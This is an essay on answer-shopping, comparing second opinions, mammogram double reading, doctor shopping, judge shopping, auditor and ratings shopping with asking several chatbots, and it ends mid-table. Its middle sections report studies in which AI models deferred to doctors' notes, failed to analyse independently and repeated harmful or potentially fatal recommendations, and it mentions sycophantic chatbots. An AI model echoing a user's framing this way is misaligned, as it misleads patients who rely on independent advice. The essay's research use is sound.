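People who seek a second opinion aren't typical patients. Among the orthopedic patients in the review by Greenfield and colleagues, 38% to 40% already doubted the first diagnosis. At a neurology clinic, 59% hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. In a group of eye patients, 41% came because their first doctor had said that nothing could be done or that the outlook was poor. These patients had more in common with answer-shoppers than the phrase "second opinion" suggests, although hoping for a different answer isn't the same as planning to keep asking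 until they get one.

If misdiagnosed patients are even modestly more likely than others to seek a second opinion, the rate of changed diagnoses can be well above the rate of mistakes. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients, and 12% of the misdiagnosed patients seek a second opinion, compared with 4% of the others. Then 12 misdiagnosed patients and 36 correctly diagnosed ones see another doctor. If that doctor is always right, 12 of the 48 diagnoses, or 25%, will change, although only 10% of the original 1,000 were wrong. This is partly good news, because it means people tend to ask when they most need to. But it doesn't mean that a patient with an ordinary complaint has a one in four chance of a wrong diagnosis.

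These rates also measure a benefit only if the second doctor was right. Mayo's announcement treated the mismatch between the two diagnoses as "the level of diagnostic error". Suppose two doctors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on 18% of the questions, and the first doctor will be right in half of those disputes. A rate close to Mayo's 21% could arise even if patients gained nothing by switching to the second answer. Mayo's specialists were probably right more often than the referring clinics, because they had more tests and more time for signs of the illness to appear. But the comparison of diagnoses didn't test this, and Mayo, which many patients visit for second opinions, has an interest in concluding that its specialists were right.

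Patients' satisfaction doesn't settle the question either. In an Israeli survey, 91% of people preferred the second opinion to the first. Among cancer patients elsewhere, 51% thought the second doctor communicated better and 41% found that doctor friendlier. People can value good communication and friendliness in a doctor who is wrong, just as they rate an agreeable chatbot highly. Over a two-year follow-up, neurology patients' satisfaction fell back to its level before the second opinion.

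A patient who arranges a second opinion controls nearly every step. The patient decides whether the first opinion needs checking, picks the second doctor, chooses what to tell them, and decides which advice to follow if the two opinions conflict. Some patients never tell the first doctor about the second opinion, for fear of giving offense. Greenfield and colleagues recommend that the first doctor help arrange the second opinion, and that the patient and both doctors then settle any differences together.

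### Two readers for every mammogram

In breast screening, the patient makes none of those choices. In England, two trained readers examine every mammogram, and each decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group makes the decision, which is called *arbitration*. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, this is the European standard, while a single reading is the norm in the United States.

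*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of English results for 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The whole process found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had noticed, with about 5,400 fewer recalls than if the first reader had decided alone.

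Those numbers probably make the process look slightly better than it is. Women cleared at arbitration didn't have further tests, so the count leaves out any cancers the arbiters wrongly dismissed. The cancers that only the second reader found also tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm.

Under the any-objection rule in screening, either reader's concern is enough for a recall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in the Netherlands, the second reader of 99,013 mammograms recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 had false alarms. The rule catches more cancers, but unlike arbitration, it can't reduce the false alarms that the first reader has already raised.

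A second reader who can see the first reader's decision is less useful. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women in England to compare mammogram readings in which the second reader could see the first decision with *blinded* readings, in which the software hid it. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding made almost no difference.

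When both readers choose to recall a woman, the recall usually goes ahead without arbitration. If seeing the first decision caused the whole gap, about 2,200 women in the unblinded group missed a review that might have spared them further tests. Of the women recalled after blinded reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after unblinded reading, and the two methods found cancer at similar rates. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between screening centers, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The blinding can't have influenced first readers, since they made their decisions before the second reader did.

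### Doctor shopping for prescriptions

*Doctor shopping* usually means getting the same kind of drug from several prescribers, often in larger amounts than the patient medically needs. For example, a patient asks one doctor for an opioid painkiller, then asks another without mentioning the first. Each doctor may write a prescription that would be reasonable if it were the only one. The patient has kept the other answers from them, just as the partner who hears on Friday night that "an AI said it was fine" hasn't been told about the other answers.

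US states responded with prescription drug monitoring programs, which are databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs each patient has received. Doctors and pharmacists can check these records before supplying more, but few did at first. In the first year of Florida's voluntary program, fewer than one in ten doctors created a login.

Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, used claims from Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, to compare states before and after they changed their rules on prescription databases. The databases had no effect where doctors were free to ignore them. In the ten states that required doctors to check them in at least some circumstances, the share of people with five or more opioid prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies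 fell by more than 15%. When New York introduced its requirement in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

Some states required a check only when the prescriber was suspicious, though a doctor can't reliably suspect a patient whose other prescriptions they haven't seen. Other states required a check for every patient. Both kinds of law reduced shopping, but the broader laws reduced excessive quantities more.

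Compulsory checks also led some people to get opioids from other states, whose databases seldom shared information. Buchmueller and Carey found no statistically significant change in opioid poisonings.

It isn't clear that the information itself caused most of the drop in prescribing. The American Economic Association describes research on Kentucky's law by Abby Alpert, Sarah Dykstra and Mireille Jacobson, who argue that prescribing fell mainly because checking the records was a hassle. If so, some patients with a real need for the drugs may have lost them too. *Opioid deprescribing* warns that monitoring can leave pain undertreated and strain patients' trust in doctors, and cites research linking monitoring to more heroin overdoses.

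A newer system in the Australian state of Victoria makes checking easier. The prescribing software displays a red alert when a patient has seen four or more prescribers of monitored drugs in 90 days. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, found that the rate of such patients fell 15.4% below the expected level when the system began, while its use was still voluntary. The rate did not drop further when checks became compulsory a year later, though the pandemic began at about the same time.

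Picco and colleagues also found that 96% of the episodes took place within a single clinic, so many of these patients may have just seen whichever doctor was free. The data could have missed visits to other clinics, but seeing several doctors isn't proof of shopping, and neither is using several chatbots.

### AI before or after the doctor's own answer

People who consult an AI model can form their own view before or after seeing its answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some saw the analysis of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before giving their own. Others answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the model could produce a table showing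 where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, but part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The model alone scored 87%, so adding a doctor didn't clearly improve on it.

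When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those doctors did not first answer on their own. Even if both orders lead to equally accurate answers, answering first lets a person see what the advice changed.

Answering before consulting the AI has a drawback if the doctor then shows the model their answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently, but evidently didn't always do so. A few participants broke the rules by pasting in only the case, and probably got a more independent opinion than those who followed the rules.

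Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect on newer models. They gave 61 difficult hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with or without a doctor's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Notes that contained the correct diagnosis raised the rate by 20.4 points, although the models may have been partly repeating what they had read.

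The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, some of which expert doctors rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps, while GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%, both at their highest reasoning settings. Lopez and colleagues also told three models that the doctor was unsure, which restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. A patient who writes "I don't know whether this is safe" might get a similar benefit, but nobody has tested that here.

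Other trials also found that AI advice usually helps doctors and sometimes misleads them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested showing doctors the AI's suggestions either after they had made a diagnosis or while they were still thinking. Accuracy rose substantially either way, but doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations.

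Doctors may also object less as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using software that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient deaths didn't change, which is reassuring but doesn't show which explanation is right.

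These results come from people with medical training, who can recognize a strange suggestion. Evidence on the public is less encouraging. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized study of chatbots as medical assistants for ordinary people, which UCSF's *Editor's Pick* features. Lopez and colleagues note that a model's help may not make such users better at identifying a condition or deciding where to seek care, even when the model does well by itself.

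### Which features mattered

The arrangements differ in who controls each step.

| Arrangement | What prompts another answer | Who picks the adviser | What the adviser sees | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-arranged second opinion | The patient's doubts or hopes | The patient | Whatever the patient provides, plus any new tests | The patient |
| Breast screening | Every mammogram | The screening program | The same images, without the first decision if blinded | A third reader or a group |
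| Doctor shopping | Wanting more of the drug | The patient | The patient's story, plus the database if the doctor checks it | Nobody, unless a doctor finds out |
| The patient's three chats | Probably an unwelcome answer | The patient | Whatever the patient types | The patient |

No study changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is partly a guess. The evidence is most direct for independence, because both mammogram readers and AI models moved toward an earlier answer when they could see it. Arbitration also has good support, because it reduced recalls overall even though the second reader raised extra alarms. Its value depends on the arbiter having no stake in either answer. The patient was a poor arbiter between the three models because a plan for Saturday gave them a reason to prefer one answer.

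A fixed rule for when to get a second opinion matters because people are quicker to doubt answers they don't like. In screening, mammograms get a second reading whether or not anyone doubts the first, and the broadest prescription laws apply whether or not the doctor distrusts the patient. For someone using chatbots, the equivalent is a rule such as "any change to a medicine gets a second answer", whatever the first one was.

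Giving every adviser the same facts prevents disagreements caused only by differences in what they were told, and it makes some errors easier to find. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, five of the 13 important changes came from a second look at scans done elsewhere. The patient taking the antidepressant could give each model the same full account, including the drug, the dose and any earlier relapse.

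If the answers still conflicted, the doctor who prescribed the tablets would be a natural person to settle the matter. That doctor chose the treatment, so isn't fully independent, but has the records and can arrange a gradual reduction in the dose.

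## Rules against shopping for courts, auditors and credit ratings

People also shop for answers outside medicine. People suing the government can sometimes choose which judge will hear the case, a company can replace an auditor who is about to criticize its accounts, and a bank selling bonds can ask several agencies for a rating and publish the highest. Other people depend on these rulings, audits and ratings, so regulators have tried to restrict the choice.

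### Courts

*Forum shopping* means filing a lawsuit in whichever court seems most likely to rule in one's favor. Plaintiffs can do this because the law often lets them choose among several courts. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) describes it as an accepted strategy that every litigant uses and that defendants can resist, for instance by objecting that the court has no jurisdiction.

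A plaintiff may choose a court for good reasons, for example because it is near the witnesses or its judges know patent law. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville note that supporters also expect competition for cases to widen access to the courts. Juan Proaño, who runs the Latino civil rights organization LULAC, told CBS News (*The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating*) that finding the best venue for clients is part of the job.

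*Judge shopping* means choosing the individual judge. Most of the 94 US federal district courts assign new cases to judges at random. But some districts have several divisions and assign each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it, so a plaintiff who files in a division with only one judge knows who will decide the case. Patent cases filed in Waco, Texas, rose from five in 2016–2017 to nearly 1,000 in 2019–2020, according to a count cited by the American Bar Association (2023). Plaintiffs in political cases have also filed in such divisions. CBS News found that two small Texas cities, Victoria and Amarillo, were the first and third most common venues for challenges to the Biden administration's policies.

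The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, compares forum shopping to striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to putting chosen jurors on the panel. Asking a model because it is good at medicine is closer to forum shopping, while asking three models and acting on the only one that approved is closer to judge shopping. It is in one way worse, because a judge shopper has to choose the judge before hearing the ruling.

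The usual remedy is random assignment. In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, issued its *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts*. The Conference asked courts to draw a judge at random from the whole district whenever a civil case seeks to block or compel enforcement of a federal law nationwide or a state law statewide. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that having a local judge matters less when the ruling will affect a whole state or the country.

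A plaintiff could try to get around the guidance by filing a narrow case with a favored judge and asking for nationwide relief a week later. The guidance therefore suggests that a case amended in this way within 30 days should be randomly reassigned.

Random assignment can greatly change a plaintiff's chances of getting a particular judge. Under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), most civil cases filed in the Dallas division go to one of ten judges by a weighted draw, and Chief Judge Reed O'Connor gets 5% of them. The district's other divisions have no such draw. KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) reports that some divisions have only one judge, and that the Trump administration now likes to bring cases to the district, where nearly all of them go to O'Connor.

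The district can do this because the policy isn't binding. Federal law lets each court divide up its own work, and the Northern District's judges decided within weeks to change nothing. Godbey (2024), then the chief judge, defended that freedom in a letter to the Senate majority leader. He also noted that any jury trial would still have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed, so judges drawn from elsewhere would have to travel.

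Almost every other district now follows the guidance, according to CBS News. Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of immigration cases during the Biden and Trump administrations. The study found that plaintiffs on both political sides shopped for courts, but only conservative ones shopped for judges. The Brennan Center attributes this difference partly to opportunity, because most single-judge divisions lean conservative. The Klermans' limited evidence suggests that neither the 2024 policy nor a 2025 Supreme Court decision restricting nationwide injunctions has curbed either kind of shopping.

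A single district that still permits judge shopping could explain much of what remains, since a plaintiff needs only one, just as an answer-shopper needs only one permissive model. The Klermans recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that piecemeal reforms are unlikely to end the practice and suggests giving both sides some say in the choice of judge. A committee that writes procedural rules has been considering a binding rule, but Bloomberg Government's *Rules Panel Tracking Response to US Judge-Shopping Guidance* (2024) reports that the committee was unsure whether it had the authority to make one.

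English courts have a different remedy for parties who shop among expert witnesses. They can let a party change experts on the condition that it discloses the first expert's opinion. The law firm BCLP's *Try before you buy the price of expert shopping* describes a dispute over a fire in which a company, Eco Top, consulted an expert, Dr N, about the cause and later wanted to replace him. The judge inferred that Dr N's opinion had gone against the company, and allowed a new expert only if Eco Top gave the other side the note recording what Dr N had said.

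### Auditors

Auditors publish an opinion on a company's accounts. The opinion can include a *going-concern* warning, which expresses substantial doubt that the company will survive the near future. This warning can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Managers often influence the choice of auditor, so they may dismiss one who seems likely to issue a warning, a practice accountants call *opinion shopping*.

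Early American research concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion didn't work, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, studied British companies and reached the opposite conclusion by comparing against the opinion a company would have received that year if it had kept its auditor. The previous year's opinion is a poor guide to that when the company's finances are getting worse.

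Suppose a company had a 50% chance of a warning last year. This year its finances are worse, and the chance is 70% with the current auditor but 50% with a new one. Switching would cut the chance by 20 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit because the chance would be the same as last year.

Nobody can observe both opinions, so Lennox estimated them. Using companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that changed, he modeled how the chance of an unfavorable opinion depended on profits, debts, size, last year's opinion and whether the auditor was new. This gave each company two predictions, and their difference measured what it stood to gain by switching:

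gain from switching = chance of an unfavorable opinion if it stays − chance if it switches

If companies with more to gain from changing auditors are more likely to dismiss theirs, they are probably shopping. In Britain, how much a company stood to gain strongly predicted whether it changed auditors.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, found the same in the United States, using 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor, all from 1996 to 1998. He attributed 17% of the dismissals, or about 140, to opinion shopping. That is fewer than one for every 100 yearly decisions to keep or dismiss an auditor. These dismissals tended to come later in the reporting year than others. Companies may have been waiting to see how bad the opinion would be, trying to leave the new auditor less time to find problems, or taking longer to find a compliant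 auditor.

Many boards have an audit committee that is supposed to protect investors from auditor shopping. The committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals that looked like shopping, but the companies went ahead anyway, and independent members were then more likely to leave the committee. Lennox couldn't tell whether these objectors had resigned or managers had pushed them out.

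Newer research suggests that the practice is still common among companies in trouble. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study by Jong-Hag Choi and colleagues of some 3,560 distressed American companies. They classed 57% as shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

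Choi and colleagues counted a company as a shopper if its decision to keep or change its auditor matched patterns that usually help companies avoid a warning. Some companies will have made that choice for other reasons, such as the auditor's fee, so the 57% is not the share that set out to avoid a warning. More worryingly, shoppers that switched auditors misstated their accounts more often than non-shoppers, while shoppers that stayed did not. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* likewise found that, after changing auditors, companies became more likely to revise accounting estimates in ways that raised their reported income, and that those doing so were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

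Not all of this shopping is harmful. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) studied American companies that avoided going-concern warnings by switching offices within the same audit firm. Companies at low risk of bankruptcy succeeded more often. Those that succeeded tended to choose offices that issued few false alarms, and their later earnings figures were of higher quality than those of companies that failed to avoid a warning. They were probably escaping overcautious auditors. Someone who asks another model because the first warns against everything may be doing the same, and a rule against all switching would prevent them from getting a better answer.

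American companies may change auditors, but they must explain the change publicly. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's guide, says that a company must report any change of auditor on a public form within four business days. The company must also disclose disagreements with the departing auditor from its two most recent fiscal years and the months since, according to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rules also cover earlier conversations with the new auditor. In a 2008 filing quoted by PLI, which trains lawyers, a company stated that it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers beforehand on the matters listed in the rule.

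Under *AS 2610*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees American auditors, a new auditor should also ask the old one about disagreements with the client, the managers' integrity and the reasons for the change before committing to the job. Both auditors must keep the answers confidential. The client has to consent to these questions. If it refuses, the new auditor should ask why and consider the refusal when deciding whether to take the job. The new auditor must still do enough work to reach an independent opinion.

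These rules have not ended opinion shopping. Lennox found it in the United States even though companies there already had to disclose disagreements with their auditors promptly. Britain had no comparable requirement to notify its stock exchange. Disclosure can make shopping more costly, and Lennox cites evidence that share prices fell when companies reported a disagreement. Choi and colleagues found that shopping declined sharply in 2004–2006, soon after Congress created the oversight board, and then returned to its previous level, but they could not say that the board caused the decline. The rules also don't cover a company that gets a more favorable opinion by threatening to leave, because it has no change of auditor to report.

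### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The issuer, meaning the company or bank selling the debt, usually pays for the rating. An issuer that can see several agencies' ratings before deciding which to publish will tend to publish the highest.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show that picking the highest rating to publish inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest and unbiased. Each rating is the true quality plus a random error, and errors above and below the truth are equally likely. The highest rating tends to be one with a large upward error.

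With two ratings, the higher error equals the midpoint of the two errors plus half the gap between them. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the midpoint averages zero and the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher rating overstates quality by 0.56 standard deviations on average. For n ratings, the formula is

average overstatement = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at an error of x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other errors are all smaller. The factor of n is there because any of the n ratings could be the highest. The highest of three ratings is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of five by about 1.16.

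When the agencies' errors are correlated, the shared part of the error raises or lowers every rating equally, so an issuer can't gain from it by shopping. The overstatement is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. The table includes a correlation of 0.46, which Chen measured among 15 recent AI models on a mixed set of questions.

| Ratings sought | Average overstatement of the best (independent errors) | Average overstatement of the best (r = 0.46) | Independent ratings the best is worth once corrected |
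|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 2.9 |

Investors who know how many ratings the issuer sought and how widely agencies' errors vary can subtract the average overstatement. Suppose a bond's true quality is 60 on a scale of 100 and errors have a standard deviation of 15. The best of three ratings will average 72.7. An investor who knows the issuer sought three ratings can subtract 12.7 and be right on average.

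The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information in the hidden ratings. The last column of the table, which assumes independent errors, shows how much is lost. After correction, the best of five ratings reduces error about as much as 2.2 independent ratings would, although the issuer paid for five.

Investors can't correct properly for ratings shopping if they don't know how many ratings each issuer sought. Suppose half of issuers seek one rating, and half seek five and publish the highest. Ratings are then overstated by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. If an investor deducts that from every rating, issuers that asked only once look 0.58 worse than they are, while the shoppers still look 0.58 better. This gives the honest issuers a reason to shop too. The value of an AI model's approval likewise depends on how many models someone asked.

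Shopping is worse for complex securities because agencies disagree more about them. If their errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on a simple bond and 15 on a complex one, the best of three ratings overstates the simple bond's quality by 4.2 points on average and the complex bond's by 12.7. Getting a second rating raises the expected best by 2.8 points for the simple bond and 8.5 for the complex one. If that rating costs the issuer the equivalent of three points, only the issuer of the complex bond will shop. Investors may also have little idea how much agencies' errors vary on a new type of security, in which case they can't work out how much to subtract even if they know the number of ratings.

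Skreta and Veldkamp also find that more competition among agencies worsens the problem, because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. If investors commissioned the ratings instead, there would be less bias, but the market for ratings could collapse.

Evidence from the years before the 2008 financial crisis only partly fits this account. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade securities rated by only one agency, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that top-rated slices of pooled debt defaulted more often when both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated them than when only one had. The paper argues that agencies had loosened their ratings to match a more lenient competitor. If so, the agencies were biased, and publishing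 every rating would not have been enough. Similarly, reporting every answer from a panel of chatbots would not be enough if the chatbots were sycophantic.

Reformers tried several kinds of disclosure. In 2008, the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the issuer didn't hire them, and to disclose which securities they had reviewed. European rules also require agencies to disclose products submitted for an initial review, even if the issuer doesn't buy a rating. In 2009, the SEC proposed that issuers reveal preliminary ratings they had obtained but not used. This would have given investors most of what they needed to correct for ratings shopping, but the SEC never adopted the rule. It did require issuers of complex securities to give other agencies the same data as the agency they hired, so that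 the others could publish unsolicited ratings, though few did.

The market for new mortgage securities collapsed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what these measures achieved. They don't seem to have removed the incentive. *Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that newer agencies entering the market for securitized debt after the crisis gave higher ratings than established ones, which became more generous as the newcomers gained business.

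### What could carry over to AI advice

Shopping is slower and more visible in these fields than with chatbots. A plaintiff has to file a public case, and a company that changes auditors must pay the new one to learn its business. The opposing party in court, or the investors who will buy the shares or bonds, also have a clear stake in the answer. The patient could ask three models for free in ten minutes and leave no record that anyone else could see. They were mostly risking their own health, and nobody was entitled to an account of what they had done.

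Rules borrowed from courts and auditors make the most sense when one person relies on another's account of what an AI said. For example, a client relies on a contractor who says that an AI checked the design, or an employer relies on an analyst who says that a model approved the figures.

An *assigned adviser* would be the equivalent of a randomly drawn judge. An engineering firm could keep a list of approved models and have software pick one at random for each safety check, so that engineers could no longer ask several models and act on whichever one approved. Random assignment works in court because only the assigned judge can issue the ruling. It would fail at the firm if managers also accepted approvals from other models, and it does little for the patient, who can stop taking tablets without anyone's permission.

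Assignment also prevents people from choosing for good reasons. The engineer may know that one model is much better at load calculations, just as a plaintiff may know which court understands patents. The software might also send confidential plans to a company the client distrusts. Drawing only from models that meet a standard of competence and privacy would reduce both problems, but if very few models qualify, an engineer may be able to guess which one will answer and word the question to suit it.

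*Disclosure of all consultations* could be as simple as a contractor reporting how many models they asked and how many approved, without handing over any chats. But checking for slanted or reworded questions requires the full transcripts, which may contain trade secrets, half-formed ideas and personal matters. The patient's transcripts would include months of conversation about depression.

People might also ask fewer questions if they had to disclose every one. An engineer who expects to explain each objection to a client has a reason to stop at the first approval, or not to ask at all, and the firm then misses errors that a second opinion would have caught. The audit rules limit this problem by requiring disclosure only when a company changes auditors. A firm could similarly require disclosure only when someone presents an AI's approval as evidence.

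Even then, the client would have to trust the contractor's account, because the contractor could use a chatbot on a personal phone. Prescription databases avoid this problem for opioids because a pharmacist has to supply the drug and can record it, but nobody plays that role when a chatbot gives an answer. A database covering every chatbot would require companies to identify their users and share what those users asked. That would be an enormous intrusion to prevent mistakes that mostly harm the person making them.

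Giving the next adviser *access to the earlier objection* is easier and suits the patient better. The English court let Eco Top change experts but made it disclose the first opinion, and American auditors have to ask their predecessors what went wrong. The patient could likewise show the next adviser the two warnings without a full history, since the warnings are all that adviser needs to respond.

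Because models often defer to an answer they can see, the next adviser should answer the question before reading the warnings, then say whether the warnings change its answer. Similarly, under the auditing standard, a new auditor who consults the previous one must still reach an independent conclusion.

Even without a rule, someone advising the patient, such as a pharmacist or the patient's partner, can ask whether anyone has advised against stopping. The patient is free not to answer, but a refusal is a reason for caution, as it is when a company won't let its old auditor speak.

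## Ways of showing disagreement between models

Software that sends one question to several models collects any warnings along with the approvals, and its designers decide how easy the warnings are to overlook.

### Answers side by side

The simplest way to show disagreement is to send every model the same prompt and display their full answers side by side, so that any warnings stay visible.

Small design choices can undo this. The website that the *LLMartini* team built for its first trial showed only the first 50 characters of each model's answer on a card. The third model's card might have read "Stopping is a reasonable choice after eight good m", cutting off any caveat. Only one model answered automatically, and users had to start the others themselves, so they could still stop at the first approval. Anyone who disliked an answer could press "Regenerate" to get another.

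The finished system splits the answers into matching passages, merges the ones that agree and colors the differences. The 18 people who tested it worked faster, with less mental effort and more satisfaction, than when they compared answers by hand. These measures don't show whether they chose the right answer. For the patient, matching passages might reveal that the approving answer omits the others' warnings about relapse. But if the system colors every difference, a disagreement about how long dizziness lasts could stand out as much as the one about whether to stop.

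Adding columns doesn't necessarily help, since Tsuchiya and Baba found that closely split panels confused people without making them more accurate.

### Summaries by another model

Some products use another model to compare the answers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, introduced a feature called Model Council in February 2026. As Shapiro (2026) describes it in *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, a subscriber types one question and three models answer it, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A synthesizer model then compares the answers, resolves conflicts "where possible", and writes a single answer that shows where the models agreed and where they didn't.

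Resolving a conflict can help if the synthesizer detects that the approving answer omitted withdrawal, but it can also remove a correct warning. The synthesizer may well share the errors of the models whose answers it compares, and the patient would have to trust it on the point where those models disagreed.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), describes two approaches used in Researcher, the part of the Copilot assistant that writes long reports. In Council, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report, and a judge model summarizes where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. In Critique, the default, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it, so the user gets a single text.

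In Microsoft's own test on 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 grading the reports, Critique scored 2.58 points higher than a single model for factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth. But if Critique's reviewer removes a warning, the user may never learn that the models disagreed. The post gives no test results for Council.

Council keeps both reports, so a user who distrusts the summary can check it. According to Microsoft's help page, users can then "choose the output" or combine insights "with higher confidence". Someone shopping for an answer could easily do either. With only two models, one warning and one approval look like a tie, even if nine models out of ten would have given the warning.

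A summary can also lose facts that only one model mentioned. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes an app that combines answers from three companies' models. The app flags disagreements, but one of its layers accepts only information that the models' consensus supports. If each model independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a rare but serious drug interaction, at least one of the three will mention it 66% of the time, but at least two will do so only 22% of the time. A filter that requires two mentions would therefore remove the warning in most of the cases where at least one model gave it.

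Having the models discuss the question first may not solve this. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports an experiment by Anthropic in which four AI agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, although one, Mythos 5, did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. This is a reason to collect the models' answers separately and give the summarizer all of them in full.

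Forcing models to agree can also lower their accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge scientific claims. They instructed some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, and from 93% to 82% in panels where most copies started from the true belief.

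Carro and colleagues also ran panels of seven that didn't have to agree. When all seven were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave in 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected themselves only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Correct dissent is therefore less likely to be lost in discussion when the models differ, but a display that reports the dissent shows it even if the dissenter later gives in.

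### What people do with visible agreement

Showing how an AI system reached its advice can make the advice more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to spot. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people, who each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed with each other, so their agreement was no evidence that it was correct.

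| Partial verdicts | Followed right advice, partial verdicts hidden | Followed right advice, partial verdicts shown | Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts hidden | Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
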